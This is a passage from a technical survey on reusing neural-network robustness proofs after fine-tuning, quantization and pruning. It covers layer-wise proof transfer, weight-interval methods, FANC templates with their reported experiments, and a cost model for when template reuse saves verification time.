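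### Checking every layer against the old proof

A template keeps one region from the old proof, while *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) keeps the abstract state at every layer. The paper considers driving software whose developers keep fine-tuning a network after verifying it. It also allows the input region to grow, for example when a vehicle encounters images unlike those in its data, but the conditions are easiest to follow when the region is fixed.

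Suppose the original network has n layers, and its proof consists of states S₁, …, Sₙ. The first layer maps the input region into S₁, each later layer maps one state into the next, and Sₙ contains only outputs with the required property. The property also holds for the modified network if

- the modified first layer maps every point of the input region into S₁,
- for each i from 1 to n − 2, the modified layer i + 1 maps every point of Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, and
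- the modified last layer maps every point of Sₙ₋₁ to an output with the property.

The last layer's outputs must have the property, but they need not stay within the old output state Sₙ. The conditions together prove the property because the first places an input in S₁, the next places it in S₂, and so on to the output. Each of the n checks involves a single layer and doesn't depend on the results of the others, so a verifier can run them in parallel.

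Cheng and Yan also allow the verifier to keep only some of the states. In a six-layer network, it might keep S₂ and S₄, then check that the first two layers map the input region into S₂, the next two map S₂ into S₄, and the last two map S₄ to outputs that satisfy the property. If it keeps just one state, the checks reduce to validity and containment, the same two conditions that apply to a template.

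Cheng and Yan reuse the states of the old proof as they are, whereas template methods widen the region first. In the example network, the old hidden state is h1 in [0.6, 1.0] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. When the weight from x1 into h1 drops to 0.9, h1 can fall to 0.56, which is outside the old state but inside the wider template. When the output weights become 0.9 and −1.1, the check passes with the old state, which gives d ≥ 0.10, but fails with the template. Widening the stored region therefore makes it easier to reuse the proof when earlier layers change, but harder when later layers change.

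When the boxes are tight, a check on a single layer leaves almost no room for change. If the layer's input is a box, interval arithmetic already gives each neuron's exact range, so any change that pushes a range outward breaks the condition, and an exact solver cannot help. Checks that span several layers leave more room because box bounds loosen with each layer, and an exact solver can find the smaller true range.

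Cheng and Yan give an example with an enlarged input region. Two inputs originally range over [−1, 1], and the box proof bounds a neuron in the second layer by 12. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, box propagation gives 12.4, so the old bound seems to fail. Mixed-integer programming, an exact optimization method that uses a 0-or-1 variable to represent whether each ReLU is on or off, shows that the neuron's value never exceeds 6.2. The old bound of 12 was loose enough that it still holds, and so does the rest of the old proof.

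The stored states must also form a complete proof by themselves. Boxes from interval verification do, but boxes taken from a zonotope proof may not, for the same reason that boxing can make a template invalid. A chain of such boxes can fail the layer-by-layer check even for the original network.

If a modified layer no longer maps its old input state into the old state Sⱼ, part of the old proof may still be usable. The verifier replaces Sⱼ with a larger state that contains the new values, propagates this state forward through the modified network, and compares it with the old state at each later layer. As soon as the new state fits inside an old one, the remaining checks apply again and the proof is complete. If it never fits, the verifier has to check the rest of the network by ordinary means. In the worst case, the failure occurs at the first layer and the verifier has to verify the whole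 network again.

Cheng and Yan tested the approach on a 1/10-scale vehicle that follows a track. Its network takes a 224 × 224 pixel camera image and outputs one number, which determines the next point to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, because the available verifiers could not handle the whole network. The input region ran from the smallest to the largest value that each input to these layers had taken on the dataset, plus a buffer. They then fine-tuned the network four times in succession, with the convolutional weights fixed, and split each new network into two parts for checking.

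The property held in all four networks. Checking a modified network took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time. Cheng and Yan attribute the much smaller saving on the first network to its short verification time, which left little to save. These figures assume that the two parts run in parallel and count only the slower one, so running one after the other could take up to twice as long. Their best reported result, 0.16%, comes from enlarging the input region with the weights unchanged, so it doesn't measure the time needed to check a modified network.

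The savings also depend on the kind of verifier. With plain box propagation, checking every layer once takes about as much work as a fresh run. Cheng and Yan used ReluVal, a verifier based on symbolic intervals, and they argue for splitting the network because each piece is a much smaller problem than the whole. Their experiment used fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which is a mild change compared with removing half the weights, and did not include quantization or pruning. Ugare and colleagues criticize the method because it handles only fully connected layers at the end of a network.

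The two methods suit different workloads. A chain of states belongs to one input region, so 729 patch queries would need 729 chains, or one chain wide enough to cover them all. A single template can serve many queries, but the verifier still has to run each query through the modified prefix.

### Proving a range of weights in advance

Both methods above run at least part of the modified network on abstract states. A verifier can avoid this if the original proof already covers the new weights. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) replaces each weight with an interval around its current value and propagates boxes through the resulting interval network. The output box contains the outputs of every network whose weights lie within the intervals. If the property holds for that box, the verifier only needs to check that each weight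 of a later network lies within its interval.

In the example network, suppose each of the six weights can move by up to r in either direction. Then h1 is at least 0.6(1 − r), and h2 is at most 0.4 + 0.8r. The uncertain output weights add further error, and the lower bound on d becomes

0.6(1 − r)² − (1 + r)(0.4 + 0.8r) = 0.2 − 2.4r − 0.2r².

At r = 0.08 the bound is still about 0.007, so one proof covers every network whose weights all lie within 0.08 of the originals. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the quantization scale, so this proof would cover any quantization with a scale of up to 0.16, provided that clamping changes no weight. It would not cover the network with a weight of 0.9, which the template check accepts, because that weight has moved by 0.1. The comparison depends only on the size of each change, regardless of whether the change helps or harms the property.

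This method works less well for pruning. Removing a weight sets it to zero, so its interval has to include zero. This is feasible for tiny weights, but intervals wide enough to cover the removal of larger weights would make the bounds too loose. The intervals also have to be much narrower in a real network than in the example, because a neuron sums many more than two inputs and the uncertainty in all their weights adds up.

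Wei and Liu designed the method for networks that continue to learn while in use. They tested it mainly on a four-layer network that predicts human motion, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, over 100 rounds of updates. Their verifier splits the input region into smaller pieces, called branches, and verifies each one. They measured coverage as the share of sampled inputs that fell in a verified branch. The table gives average times per round.

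| Weights that change | Method | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| all layers | verification from scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| all layers | old branches kept | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| all layers | old branches and weight intervals | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
| last layer only | verification from scratch | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| last layer only | old branches and stored states | 0.47 s | 93.69% |
| last layer only | old branches, stored states and weight intervals | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

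Keeping the old branches was enough to make verification about three times as fast, because the verifier no longer had to search for a good way to divide the input region. This speedup doesn't require the weights to stay within any range. When all layers changed, the weight intervals made verification faster by a further factor of nine but reduced coverage by about half a percentage point. When only the last layer changed, Wei and Liu could also store the states at the last unchanged layer and start from there, which is the unchanged-prefix case described earlier. On an image classifier, the old branches and weight intervals together reduced verification time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

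The updates in these tests were small. In the motion network, the largest weight change in one round was about 0.0005, and Wei and Liu set the interval range to five times that, about 0.0025. Rounding a layer to 8 bits when its largest weight is 0.5 can move a weight by about 0.002, so some quantized networks might fit within such intervals, but Wei and Liu tested only changes from further training. Larger changes need wider intervals, which reduce coverage. The speedup also fell as the weights changed faster. Once a weight leaves its interval, the verifier must build a new interval network around the current weights. Wei and Liu propose doing this in the background while the old one is still in use.

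An interval of fixed width around every weight may be much smaller than the full set of safe weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) instead look for the largest connected region of weights that they can certify. If an update falls outside this region, they project it back in, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the data or training algorithm behind the update. They apply this to models that learn a series of tasks and to fine-tuning foundation models. Projection is harder to combine with quantization, which restricts weights to a fixed grid. The projected weights may fall between grid points, and rounding them can move them back outside the certified region.

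## How are templates carried to quantized and pruned networks?

A template is usable on a modified network only if it passes the validity and containment checks. Ugare and colleagues propose a method for building templates that are likely to pass both after compression, and implement it in a tool named FANC. FANC builds templates once on the original network, adjusts them slightly for each modified network, and verifies that network with the templates that are valid for it.

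### Building several templates per image

FANC starts from noise around the image, as proof sharing does for patches, but limits the noise to one part of the image at a time. It fixes a template layer k, divides the image into squares of κ × κ pixels, and processes each square as follows.

1. Find the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the property when every pixel in the square may change by up to ε and all other pixels keep their values.
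2. Propagate this input region through the first k layers of the original network.
3. Store the smallest box around the resulting zonotope as a template.

If κ equals the width of the image, there is one square and one template. Ugare and colleagues equate this special case with the method introduced in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of proof sharing. Smaller squares give more templates. A query needs only one valid template that contains it, so if compression changes the weights and invalidates some templates, another may still contain the query.

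A template built from noise in one corner can also contain queries about pixels elsewhere. Ugare and colleagues observed that the network maps quite different perturbations to increasingly similar regions in later layers. They therefore use noise templates for all their attacks, including rotation and brightening.

The search in step 1 is deliberately rough. Because DeepZ is not monotonic, the tool tries values of the form 1/2ⁱ instead of using binary search, and it typically needs five to ten attempts to obtain a valid template. A precise maximum may not be desirable, since an ε slightly below it often gave templates that worked for more of the modified networks. This is probably because a smaller region leaves a larger margin at the output, so the later weights can change more before the proof fails.

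The published algorithm does not check whether the template is still valid after step 3 replaces the zonotope with a box. In an introductory example, Ugare and colleagues describe enlarging the box at layer k for as long as the property remains provable, which would ensure that the template is valid, but their algorithm for real networks does not include this step. A stored template may therefore be invalid even for the original network. The tool is still sound because it checks every template on the network being verified before using it.

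### Adjusting a template with a single image

Changing the weights in the prefix changes a query's abstract state, which may then no longer fit inside the template. Ugare and colleagues found in their experiments that the state usually left the template at only a few neurons. Enlarging the template at every neuron could make it invalid, and repeating the whole search for each modified network would take too long, so they wanted a quick way to find the neurons where the template needed to be larger.

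Their solution is to run only the unperturbed image X through the modified prefix. This takes one ordinary forward pass through k layers and no abstract interpretation. The result is a point y, with one value yᵢ for each neuron at layer k. The tool draws a box of fixed radius ρ around y and joins it with the old template, meaning that it takes the smallest box that contains both. If the old template had the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for neuron i, the new one has

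[min(lᵢ, yᵢ − ρ), max(uᵢ, yᵢ + ρ)].

The template's interval for neuron i widens only if yᵢ has come within ρ of one of the interval's ends or moved past it.

The radius must suit the network. In the running example, the template is h1 in [0.5, 1.1] and h2 in [0, 0.45]. Suppose compression reduces both weights into h1 from 1 to 0.8. The first input region then gives h1 in [0.48, 0.80] and h2 in [0, 0.4], so the query extends 0.02 below the template's lower limit on h1. The image (0.5, 0.3) maps to h1 = 0.64 and h2 = 0.2. With a radius of 0.17, the join reduces the lower limit on h1 to 0.47 and doesn't change the limits on h2. The new template contains the query and is still valid, because the smallest score difference in it is 0.47 − 0.45 = 0.02.

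A radius of 0.1 would change nothing here, since 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.54 lies inside the old interval. A radius of 0.2 would lower the limit to 0.44, and the score difference could fall to −0.01, which would make the template invalid. Only radii from 0.16 to just under 0.19 work. Ugare and colleagues say they will discuss the radius in their evaluation but never give its value, so we don't know how sensitive their results are to this choice.

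The join helps with containment, but it is not designed to make the adjusted templates valid. Ugare and colleagues call the step a heuristic and expect a large share of the adjusted templates to be valid.

### Verifying the modified network

For each modified network, the tool runs the following procedure on the queries about one image.

1. Propagate every adjusted template through the modified suffix and discard those from which DeepZ cannot prove the property.
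2. Propagate the next query through the modified prefix.
3. If its abstract state lies inside one of the remaining templates, certify the query and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, continue the ordinary proof from layer k to the output. If this fails, stop and report "unknown" for the whole set of queries.

Steps 1 and 3 enforce the two conditions for a sound transfer. Ugare and colleagues claim that step 4 makes the tool at least as precise as the verifier it speeds up. As in proof sharing, this precision claim holds only if resuming from layer k gives the same result as an uninterrupted run, which depends on what the tool keeps at that layer.

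As stated, the algorithm starts the fallback from the set of points that the abstract state represents. For boxes, this is the same as starting from the abstract state itself, because the set determines the box. For zonotopes, the program must pass on the centre and the matrix unchanged for step 4 to repeat exactly what DeepZ would have done. If it passes on only the interval of each neuron, which is all the containment check needs, the relations between neurons are lost.

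For example, a fallback that starts from the box would report "unknown" on the wider query from the first section, although plain DeepZ proves the property. The tool should therefore use the box for the comparison and keep the full zonotope for the fallback. For verifiers that compute bounds by substituting back through earlier layers, the tool would also have to keep the constraints from the prefix.

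Storing the templates as boxes does not affect this argument, because a miss only leads to the fallback. Ugare and colleagues also write that the tool proves the same number of properties as the baseline, although the previous section showed that a template can certify queries on which a fresh DeepZ run fails. Their evaluation reports times and containment rates but not the number of queries proved, so no measurements support their claim.

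### A distance that predicts success

Templates will not transfer between two arbitrary networks, so Ugare and colleagues define a distance to describe which modified networks are close enough. Let aₖ(X) be the vector of neuron values at layer k of the original network on input X, and a′ₖ(X) the corresponding vector in the modified network. For a finite set S of inputs, such as part of the test set, the distance is

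c = the largest value of ‖aₖ(X) − a′ₖ(X)‖ / ‖aₖ(X)‖ over all X in S and all layers k.

In the experiments, the norm ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value in the vector, so a distance of 0.1 means that no neuron's value moved by more than a tenth of the largest value in its layer, for any input in S. In the running example, when the weights into h1 drop to 0.8, the hidden values for the image go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.64, 0.2), a relative change of 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 at that layer.

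Computing c takes only ordinary forward passes, so a developer can do it before deciding whether to try a transfer. But c is measured on sample inputs and does not bound the difference between the two networks on other inputs. Ugare and colleagues point out that the networks may differ by more than c on a perturbed version of an image in S, and the proof is about perturbed images.

The property can therefore be false even when the distance is small. Suppose the first hidden neuron of the example is changed to h1 = ReLU(−0.8·x1 + 4·x2). It still equals 0.8 at the image (0.5, 0.3), so c is zero if S contains only this image. But at (0.6, 0.2), which lies in the input region, h1 is 0.32 and h2 is 0.4, so the network chooses the wrong class. A much larger S would make such a coincidence unlikely, but only the two soundness checks rule it out.

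### The experiments

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four image classifiers. The width of the squares determines the number of templates per image, since MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Square width κ | Templates per image | Template layer k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN7-MNIST | 7 fully connected | 1,400 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
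| CONV2-MNIST | 2 convolutional, 4 fully connected | 2,456 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| FCN7-CIFAR | 7 fully connected | 1,400 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| CONV4-CIFAR | 4 convolutional, 4 fully connected | 8,960 | 32 | 1 | 3 |

They chose κ and k for each network by trying several values on a few images, using random three-pixel queries on the original network. They then used the same values for every attack and every compressed version of that network. Das and colleagues later criticized this kind of manual tuning because it doesn't scale to the many combinations of network, training method and attack that a developer may face.

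All four networks were trained to be provably robust against patches. Ugare and colleagues left out ordinarily trained networks because DeepZ failed on most of their queries even before compression. The results therefore apply to networks already prepared for verification.

The baseline was DeepZ without templates. For quantization, they verified 25 random images per network in 16-bit floating point (float16), 16-bit integers (int16) and 8-bit integers (int8). All weights in a layer shared one scale. The attacks were those described in the first section: patches, random and central sets of three pixels and, for MNIST only, rotation and brightening. For pruning, they used 10 images and only the patch attack.

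### Results for quantized networks

The median speedup on quantized networks was 1.55 over all networks and attacks, and the highest was 4.1, for brightening on the float16 version of FCN7-MNIST. These figures exclude the time spent creating templates. Each range in the table below covers the lowest to the highest value across attacks. The last column gives the end-to-end speedup, including template creation, for verifying the original network and one quantized version.

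| Network | Precision | Distance c | Valid templates | Containment rate | Speedup | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN7-MNIST | float16 | 0.0000002 | 75% | 95–99% | 2.25–4.13 | 1.80–2.27 |
| FCN7-MNIST | int16 | 0.000002 | 75% | 91–99% | 2.03–3.28 | 1.74–2.23 |
| FCN7-MNIST | int8 | 0.038 | 78% | 86–98% | 1.57–3.93 | 1.56–2.35 |
| CONV2-MNIST | float16 | 0.0000024 | 84% | 54–98% | 1.28–2.51 | 1.17–2.06 |
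| CONV2-MNIST | int16 | 0.000012 | 84% | 41–97% | 1.32–2.00 | 1.18–1.85 |
| CONV2-MNIST | int8 | 0.116 | 85% | 52–97% | 1.34–1.61 | 1.22–1.64 |
| FCN7-CIFAR | float16 | 0.0023 | 54% | 79–91% | 1.50–1.64 | 1.15–1.29 |
| FCN7-CIFAR | int16 | 0.078 | 54% | 74–89% | 1.47–1.75 | 1.21–1.30 |
| FCN7-CIFAR | int8 | 0.23 | 28% | 54–64% | 1.00–1.14 | 0.99–1.10 |
| CONV4-CIFAR | float16 | 0.000079 | 48% | 59–69% | 1.28–1.41 | 1.09–1.20 |
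| CONV4-CIFAR | int16 | 0.00074 | 48% | 53–66% | 1.25–1.39 | 1.08–1.19 |
| CONV4-CIFAR | int8 | 0.036 | 47% | 46–49% | 1.19–1.28 | 1.07–1.15 |

The paper's text and tables disagree in places, and the figures here come from the tables. The text reports end-to-end speedups between 1.1 and 2.27, with the int8 version of FCN7-CIFAR as the only exception. In the table, speedups range from 0.99 to 2.35, and four of the CONV4-CIFAR results are also below 1.1. The distance of the int8 version of FCN7-CIFAR is 1.92 in the text and 0.23 in the table. Either value makes it the most distant of the quantized networks, and it is also the one for which transfer failed. On random three-pixel queries, DeepZ alone and FANC both took 70.31 seconds per image, so the time spent creating templates made FANC slightly slower overall.

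The median of the 48 end-to-end figures is about 1.29, below the headline median of 1.55. Template creation accounts for part of the difference. It took 11.21 seconds per image for FCN7-MNIST, 6.93 for CONV2-MNIST, 26.48 for FCN7-CIFAR and 31.62 for CONV4-CIFAR. A developer verifying several quantized versions creates the templates only once, so the saving grows towards the figures in the "Speedup" column.

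The end-to-end figures also include the time saved on the original network. A developer who already has a proof for that network, made without templates, gains less. For a single float16 version under the patch attack, the speedup (DeepZ time divided by the sum of the transfer and template creation times) is then 1.23 for FCN7-MNIST, 1.10 for CONV2-MNIST, 1.06 for FCN7-CIFAR and 1.09 for CONV4-CIFAR.

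Rounding to float16 hardly changes FCN7-MNIST, with a distance of 0.0000002, yet a quarter of its adjusted templates are invalid. The causes must therefore lie mostly in how the templates are constructed, either in the boxing of zonotopes or in the widening by the radius ρ, rather than in quantization. Only FCN7-CIFAR shows a clear effect of precision, with the share of valid templates falling from 54% at int16 to 28% at int8.

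The reported containment rates are hard to reconcile with these shares. CONV4-CIFAR has one template per image, so its containment rate cannot exceed the share of images whose template is valid. That share is 48% at float16, but the reported rates are 59% to 69%. The rates may include templates that failed the validity check, or the two measurements may have used different images. The first explanation would also fit the int8 version of FCN7-CIFAR, where 64% of the random three-pixel queries reportedly lay inside a template but the tool saved no time.

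### Results for pruned networks

For pruning, Ugare and colleagues removed the smallest weights of the fully connected layers in steps of 10% and verified the network after each step. They created the templates once, on the unpruned network. The table gives the speedup at selected steps, with the distance c in brackets.

| Weights removed | FCN7-MNIST | CONV2-MNIST | FCN7-CIFAR | CONV4-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
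| 0% | 2.80 (0) | 1.50 (0) | 1.87 (0) | 1.41 (0.00023) |
| 30% | 2.75 (0.027) | 1.53 (0.009) | 1.71 (0.0042) | 1.41 (0.00023) |
| 50% | 2.77 (0.069) | 1.51 (0.039) | 1.55 (0.015) | 1.44 (0.00023) |
| 60% | 2.78 (0.10) | 1.49 (0.086) | 1.46 (0.016) | 1.41 (0.014) |
| 70% | 1.09 (0.16) | 1.48 (0.16) | 1.40 (0.041) | 1.41 (0.014) |
| 80% | 0.97 (0.27) | 1.36 (0.27) | 1.27 (0.078) | 1.40 (0.015) |
| 90% | 0.99 (0.62) | 0.97 (0.47) | 1.16 (0.30) | 1.31 (0.017) |
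| all ten versions, with template creation | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.36 |

On FCN7-MNIST, the speedup stays near 2.8 until 60% of the weights are pruned, then drops sharply at 70%. At 80%, verification takes slightly longer with templates than without. The overall speedup of 1.73 includes these heavily pruned networks. For the seven versions up to 60%, templates reduce the total time from 213 to 88 seconds per image, a speedup of 2.4 including template creation. Ugare and colleagues don't report validity or containment for pruned networks, so it is unclear whether the templates became invalid at 70% or no longer contained the queries.

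On FCN7-CIFAR, by contrast, the speedup declined because DeepZ alone became faster. Its time per image fell from 81.0 seconds on the unpruned network to 49.0 seconds at 90% pruning, while FANC's barely changed, from 43.3 to 42.1 seconds. This may be because sparser networks have fewer unstable neurons, each of which adds a noise symbol to the zonotope, but the paper does not report how many there were.

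CONV4-CIFAR is the most stable of the four, partly because its templates are at layer 3, among the convolutional layers, which the experiment does not prune. Unless further training changes those layers, only the templates' validity is in question.

The top row of the table gives the speedup without transfer, where the tool uses the templates on the same network it built them on and shares proofs between the queries about one image. On FCN7-MNIST, this speedup is 2.80, practically the same as after moderate pruning. Transfer therefore preserves the speedup without a new search for templates. On this network, the search takes about as long as verifying one pruned version, so repeating it for each version would reduce the speedup to about 1.4, assuming that fresh templates work equally well. For versions pruned by 70% or more, fresh templates might be the better choice, since 11 seconds to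 create them and 11 to verify the network would be less than the 26 to 29 seconds that verification took with the transferred templates. Ugare and colleagues did not test this.

### How well the distance predicts the speedup

Ugare and colleagues describe the speedup as inversely proportional to c. They suggest that if a version with c = 0.1 is verified twice as fast, a version with a smaller c will probably have a larger speedup. The pruning results look more like a threshold. On FCN7-MNIST the speedup does not change with c up to 0.10 and is nearly gone at 0.16, the value at 70% pruning. (The paper's text gives 0.1 for the 70% version, but its table lists that value at 60%.) CONV2-MNIST also reaches 0.16 at 70%, but it keeps its full speedup there and loses it only between 0.27 and 0.47, so a threshold learned on one network does not carry over to another.

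Among the quantized versions of FCN7-MNIST, the speedups are sometimes in the reverse of the predicted order. For random three-pixel queries, the speedup rises from 3.03 at float16 to 3.93 at int8, although the int8 version is by far the more distant. For brightening, it falls from 4.13 to 2.80, as predicted. The distance for the CONV4-CIFAR version with no weights removed is also slightly odd, since the table lists it as 0.00023 when it should be zero. As a rule of thumb, c is good for spotting versions so far from the original that a transfer will fail, but it is a poor guide to how much time a successful transfer will save.

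### What the adjustment and the extra templates contribute

Ugare and colleagues also ran the tool on quantized networks with the original templates, skipping the adjustment step. The overall speedup fell from 1.5 to 1.26. On FCN7-CIFAR with 30% of its weights removed, it fell from about 1.7 to about 1.4. The adjustment step, a single forward pass per image and modified network, therefore accounts for a large part of the benefit, although the comparison used only one value of ρ, which was not disclosed.

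A second comparison replaced the set of templates with the single whole-image template of Sprecher and colleagues and left everything else unchanged. Averaged over the four networks, verification with the set was between 1.04 and 1.27 times as fast as with the single template, depending on the attack and the type of compression. The gain was greatest for int8 networks. On the int8 version of FCN7-MNIST, the set raised the containment rate for random three-pixel queries from 73% to 98% and made verification 1.64 times as fast. For patches, it raised the rate from 74% to 91% and made verification 1.35 times as fast.

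Fischer and colleagues found the opposite on unmodified networks, where extra templates barely raised the containment rate and slowed verification down. Extra templates help more on compressed networks because a single template can fail the validity check, which loses the entire time saving for that image. But part of the difference between the results may come from how time was measured. Fischer and colleagues included the time for building templates. If the comparison by Ugare and colleagues leaves it out, as their main tables do, it understates the time needed to use sixteen templates.

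Using more templates did not help in every case. On the int8 version of CONV4-CIFAR, whole-image templates contained 49% of the queries on average, compared with 44% for 16-pixel squares and 45% for 8-pixel squares. Tuning had selected a single template per image for that network, so the two methods were identical and the gain was zero.

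## When does reuse save time, and when does it waste it?

When a query falls inside a valid template, the verifier skips the suffix. Every other query takes slightly longer than it would without templates, because the verifier first compares it with them. Das and colleagues use a simple model of running time to work out when templates save time overall, and they measure how often queries fall outside the templates on networks trained in different ways. They find that the same template policy can nearly halve the verification time of one network and increase that of another.

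### The cost model

Take an image with r queries and a network with L layers. Suppose the verifier needs the same time ν to take any query through any layer. Without templates, verification then takes rLν. With m templates at layer k, the time has four parts:

- building the templates takes λmLν, where λ is the number of ordinary proofs that would take as long as building one template (it has nothing to do with the slope λ in the ReLU formula);
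- taking all queries through the prefix takes rkν;
- comparing them with the templates takes rηm, where η is the time for one comparison;
- finishing the queries that miss takes r(1 − ρ)(L − k)ν, where ρ is the containment rate.

Dividing the sum by rLν gives the new time as a fraction of the old one:

λm/r + k/L + ηm/(Lν) + (1 − ρ)(L − k)/L.

Since k/L and (L − k)/L add up to 1, the speedup is

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

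The second term in the denominator is the time spent building templates, spread over all queries. The third is the lookup time, and the last is the work saved. Fischer and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula.

A favourable case might have 729 patch queries on a seven-layer network, with one template at layer 2 that contains 85% of them. If the template takes as long to build as seven ordinary proofs and the lookup term is 0.01, the denominator is 1 + 0.0096 + 0.01 − 0.607 = 0.412, so verification is about 2.4 times as fast as without the template. If the template contains no queries, the denominator is 1.02 and verification takes 2% longer.

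Reuse pays only if the containment rate exceeds

ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

In this example, the break-even rate is about 3% at layer 2 and 14% at layer 6, where a match saves only one layer. The highest possible speedup, with perfect containment and no overhead, is L/k, or 3.5 at layer 2 and 1.17 at layer 6.

We can check the formula against the patch experiments on the smaller MNIST network. The predictions below use the same λ and lookup term as the example.

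| Template layer | Containment rate | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 2.08 | 1.72 |

The formula ranks the layers correctly but overestimates the speedup, probably mostly because it leaves out the time spent building the template. Fischer and colleagues calculate that a template at layer 2 that caught every query would give a speedup of 2.68 if comparisons took no time. The prefix and the template search would then take 37% of the original time. If all layers take equally long, the prefix accounts for 29%, since it covers two of the seven layers, and the search takes the remaining 9%, about as long as 60 patch queries. The search may be slow partly because each attempt propagates noise on 784 pixels instead of four, which gives the zonotope far more noise symbols.

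### Why a single noise query gains nothing

Robustness to uniform noise takes one query per image, so r = 1 and all the time spent building the template is added to that query. Building a template requires at least one complete proof, so λ is at least 1, while the saving (L − k)/L is always less than 1. The denominator therefore exceeds 1 at any containment rate. With λ = 7 and the other values from the example, verification takes about seven times as long even if containment is certain. At a containment rate of 85%, the template starts to save time at 12 queries. Consistent with this, Ugare and colleagues report that their method of building templates for each image gives no overall speedup for uniform noise.

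The alternative is to build templates beforehand and share them between images. Fischer and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. For each class, they computed the abstract states of noise queries on training images, grouped similar ones, and drew a box around each group. An exact solver checked whether each box was valid. They then merged boxes where possible and widened them in steps of 5% as long as the solver could still prove the property.

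With up to 25 templates per class at each of layers 3 and 4, the templates contained 60.6% of the test images' queries at a noise level of 0.05. Verifying the whole test set took 241 seconds instead of 292, a speedup of 1.21. At a noise level of 0.1, the templates contained 49.2% of the queries and the speedup was 1.13. With one template per class, they contained only 21.3% at a noise level of 0.05.

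The formula explains why so many matches save little work. About half occurred at layer 3 and skipped two of the five layers, and the rest occurred at layer 4 and skipped one. Together they save 18% of the work, for a speedup of 1.22 before overheads. The reported times also exclude building the templates, which a developer has to do again for each network. Cutting off corners of the boxes that contained counterexamples raised the containment rate to 65.2%, but the comparisons took longer and the total time rose slightly.

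*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing approaches, including those with shared templates, still analyse noise regions one at a time.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The containment rate is the only quantity in the formula that can't be calculated in advance. Das and colleagues explain it partly by the stability of neurons. A stable neuron stays on or stays off throughout a query's region, while an unstable one may be either, which loosens the enclosure.

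A template's unstable neurons include every neuron that is unstable in at least one of the queries that the template contains. If neuron j has the interval [l, u] in a query, with l < 0 < u, and the interval [l′, u′] in a template that contains the query, then l′ ≤ l < 0 < u ≤ u′, so j is unstable in the template too.

The argument compares intervals before the ReLU. If a template instead stores values after the ReLU, as in the running example, an unstable neuron's interval in a box query runs from zero to some positive number. The template must contain that interval, so it still allows the neuron to be on or off, and the next layer receives the wider range.

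A template that contains several queries can therefore have many unstable neurons even if each query has only a few. For example, if a layer has four neurons and a different one is unstable in each of four queries, every query has three stable neurons, but a template that contains all four queries has none. Such a template may be too imprecise for the verifier to prove anything from it.

Das and colleagues measure how spread out instabilities are by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. In the example, this share is 0% at p = 1 and 100% at p = 0.75.

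The measure limits how many neurons can be stable in a template. If a template contains a fraction ρ of the queries, each of its stable neurons is stable in all of those queries, so the template's share of stable neurons can't exceed the share of jointly stable neurons at p = ρ. The template's share can be much lower. In the example, a template for three of the four queries has one stable neuron, 25% of the layer, although the limit at p = 0.75 is 100%.

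The true share can also be lower because a neuron may be always on in some queries and always off in others. Such a neuron is stable in each query but unstable in a template that contains both kinds of query. Das and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments.

### How training, layer and dataset affect containment

For the limit study, Das and colleagues trained six networks on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, all with seven layers of 200 neurons. One network per dataset had standard training, which aims only at accuracy. Another was trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful change to each training image so that the network can learn to withstand it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The other four were trained with methods that use bounds from verification during training: CertifiedPatchDefense (CPD) against patches, SABR, TAPS, and CURE, which targets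 several kinds of perturbation at once.

The experiments ran 100 images per network through DeepZ, with one noise template per layer. Each image had 1,000 queries that changed between 1 and 30 random pixels. The experiments also tested patches on both datasets and, on MNIST, combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness. Splitting each of those three ranges into 4, 6, 8 or 10 parts gives 64, 216, 512 or 1,000 queries. With λ = 7, building one template takes 11% of the baseline time at the coarsest split and less than 1% at the finest.

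The standard and PGD networks generally had the lowest containment rates. On MNIST the difference was greatest in the early layers, but on CIFAR-10 it persisted throughout the network. Das and colleagues suggest that certified training makes a network rely on features that change little under perturbation, so queries about the same image lead to similar states.

Containment rates still differed greatly among networks with certified training. At layer 2 on MNIST, a template contained roughly 80% of the random-pixel queries on the TAPS network but less than 60% on the CPD network. Rates rose in later layers, as in the earlier experiments, and were very low at layer 1 in most networks. The SABR and TAPS networks were exceptions on MNIST, where templates contained some queries even at layer 1, but their layer 1 rates on CIFAR-10 were also very low.

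Containment was usually higher when more neurons were jointly stable. At layer 1, the share of jointly stable neurons fell steeply as the threshold p rose, so a template for most of the queries would have needed many unstable neurons. The share fell much less in later layers.

The early layers of the standard and PGD networks on CIFAR-10 were an exception to this pattern, with high joint stability but low containment. Stability depends only on where an interval lies relative to zero. A neuron with the interval [2, 3] in one query and [5, 6] in another is stable in both, but a template for both queries must cover [2, 6]. The templates may also have been too narrow, since DeepZ can usually prove only a small noise level for a network without certified training. The study used only templates made from noise, so it does not show whether another construction would have done better in these layers.

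The CURE network on MNIST shows why the whole curve matters. Few of its neurons were stable in nearly all queries, but templates at layer 2 and later still contained 60% to 80% of the queries. A template can save time on other queries even if it leaves out those with unusual instabilities.

### How FastCert decides whether to use templates

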